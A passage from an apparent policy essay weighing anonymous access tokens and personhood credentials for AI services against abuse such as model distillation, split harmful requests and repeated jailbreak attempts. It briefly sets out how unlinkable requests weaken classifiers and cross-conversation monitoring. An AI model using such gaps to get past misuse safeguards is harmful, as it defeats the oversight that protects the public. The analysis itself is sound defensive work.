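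Intermediaries like these may not keep their access to AI models for long. When an AI company detects abuse, it sees only the intermediary as its customer, so it may cut off everyone who uses the intermediary. OpenAI may do this to an app that sends no safety identifiers. The intermediaries' traffic also resembles that of the resale networks Anthropic tries to shut down.

### What tokens can and can't do about misuse

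Anonymous limits work best against misuse that depends on volume. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. If Anthropic had required a personhood credential and allowed each holder 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed credentials from more than 16,000 people. Anthropic could have enforced that limit without knowing who any of them were or where they connected from.

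Usage limits do little against someone who needs only a few answers and can solve a CAPTCHA or prove they are human as easily as anyone else. If abusers and honest people are equally likely to hold a token, a request that comes with one is no more or less likely to be harmful. The company still needs a text classifier, and a chemist with a perfect credential would face the same false positives as before.

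Unlinkable requests also prevent the comparisons across conversations that AI companies use to detect a harmful plan split into parts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing depends on such comparisons. The April version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* concedes that its system can't support lists of banned clients or audits of a bot's behaviour.

A hidden balance can recover part of what is lost. Suppose each user starts with 20 credits and loses five for every flagged request. If the classifier flagged every attempt, the attacker whose 300 slightly altered jailbreaks had a 95% chance of success would run out of credits after four attempts, and the chance would fall to about 4%. The balance doesn't stop a plan whose parts all look harmless, because none of them would be flagged. An honest toxicologist would also lose access after four false positives, and the company couldn't find her balance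 to restore it unless she linked herself to the flagged requests.

A personhood credential would give the company more information, because each user keeps one pseudonym with that company. The company could compare all of a person's conversations and ban that person without learning their name. This seems the most promising arrangement for the reporter who can't upload a passport, provided that the conversations don't reveal the reporter's identity.

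*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes something closer to complete anonymity for paid AI services. A user pays a deposit and can then send hundreds of requests that the company can't link to the user or to each other. The company can destroy part of the deposit as a penalty for breaking the rules, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. It can't keep that money, so it has no direct financial reason to invent violations. It must also record each penalty publicly, so outsiders can see how often it imposes them.

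That deals with dishonest penalties better than mistaken ones. If the company relied on a classifier whose flags were correct 2% of the time, 98% of the destroyed deposits would belong to honest people. Outsiders could judge individual cases only if the company published the evidence, which might include the private prompt.

Several people who replied to the proposal doubted that it would keep users anonymous. Some argued that users' prompts would eventually identify them. A former Hugging Face engineer replied that hiding who paid and hiding what they wrote are separate problems that need separate tools. The engineer also pointed out that an AI company sees how long each answer is and how quickly the model produces it, and could use those details to group requests by user. In vLLM, software for running language models, a flaw that its developers have since fixed let response times reveal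 whether two requests began with the same text.

### Objections to the credentials themselves

Some people will lack whatever the issuer asks for. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, use Apple hardware to check that the user is legitimate. In 2023 Google abandoned a more intrusive plan that would have let websites see, and refuse, particular browsers and operating systems. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood recommend accepting many kinds of check, so that someone without a recent phone could solve a CAPTCHA instead. But attackers will choose whichever check is easiest to cheat, so a token is only as trustworthy as the weakest check the issuer accepts. A refugee with a temporary paper permit might be better served by an issuer who already knows them, such as a university or an aid organisation, if AI companies were willing to trust that issuer.

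Issuers would also gain power over who gets access. Adding more issuers to limit that power can weaken privacy, because the set of issuers a person uses can identify them. With ten issuers, there are 1,024 possible combinations. PACT would hide which issuer a person used, but then a website can't easily tell which issuer is vouching for abusers. Mozilla suggests calculating a score for each issuer from encrypted reports, without revealing which issuer any one user chose. Honest people can suffer until someone finds the source of the abuse. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood note that if attackers defeat one attester, services may have to distrust every token from the same issuer, including those of people who passed a different check.

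People can also sell or share tokens, since nothing in a basic token ties it to its owner. Cloudflare capped each batch at 100, so collecting a million tokens would take at least 10,000 solved CAPTCHAs. Changing the key every few days would make old tokens worthless. Personhood credentials would require holders to prove themselves again periodically, and a person who sold one would risk losing their own access if the buyer got it banned. That risk might deter someone who uses Claude every day, but it would hardly deter someone who has never wanted an account. At $50 each, 16,000 credentials would cost $800,000, which a large AI lab could afford.

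The hardest objection to answer is that a voluntary proof can become compulsory. Cloudflare itself warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." It replies that websites already demand accounts and block VPNs, so the alternative to anonymous proof is usually more tracking. It also says developers should stop if people can no longer reach the web with a device or browser they built themselves. That rule is reasonable for the open web, but a company selling access to its own AI model has less reason to follow it.

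PACT's designers want people without a token to fall back on today's methods, including CAPTCHAs and account creation. But Mozilla says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, which gives services a reason to drop them. Someone who declines an anonymous credential when most others accept one could then look suspicious and have no alternative but to show a passport.
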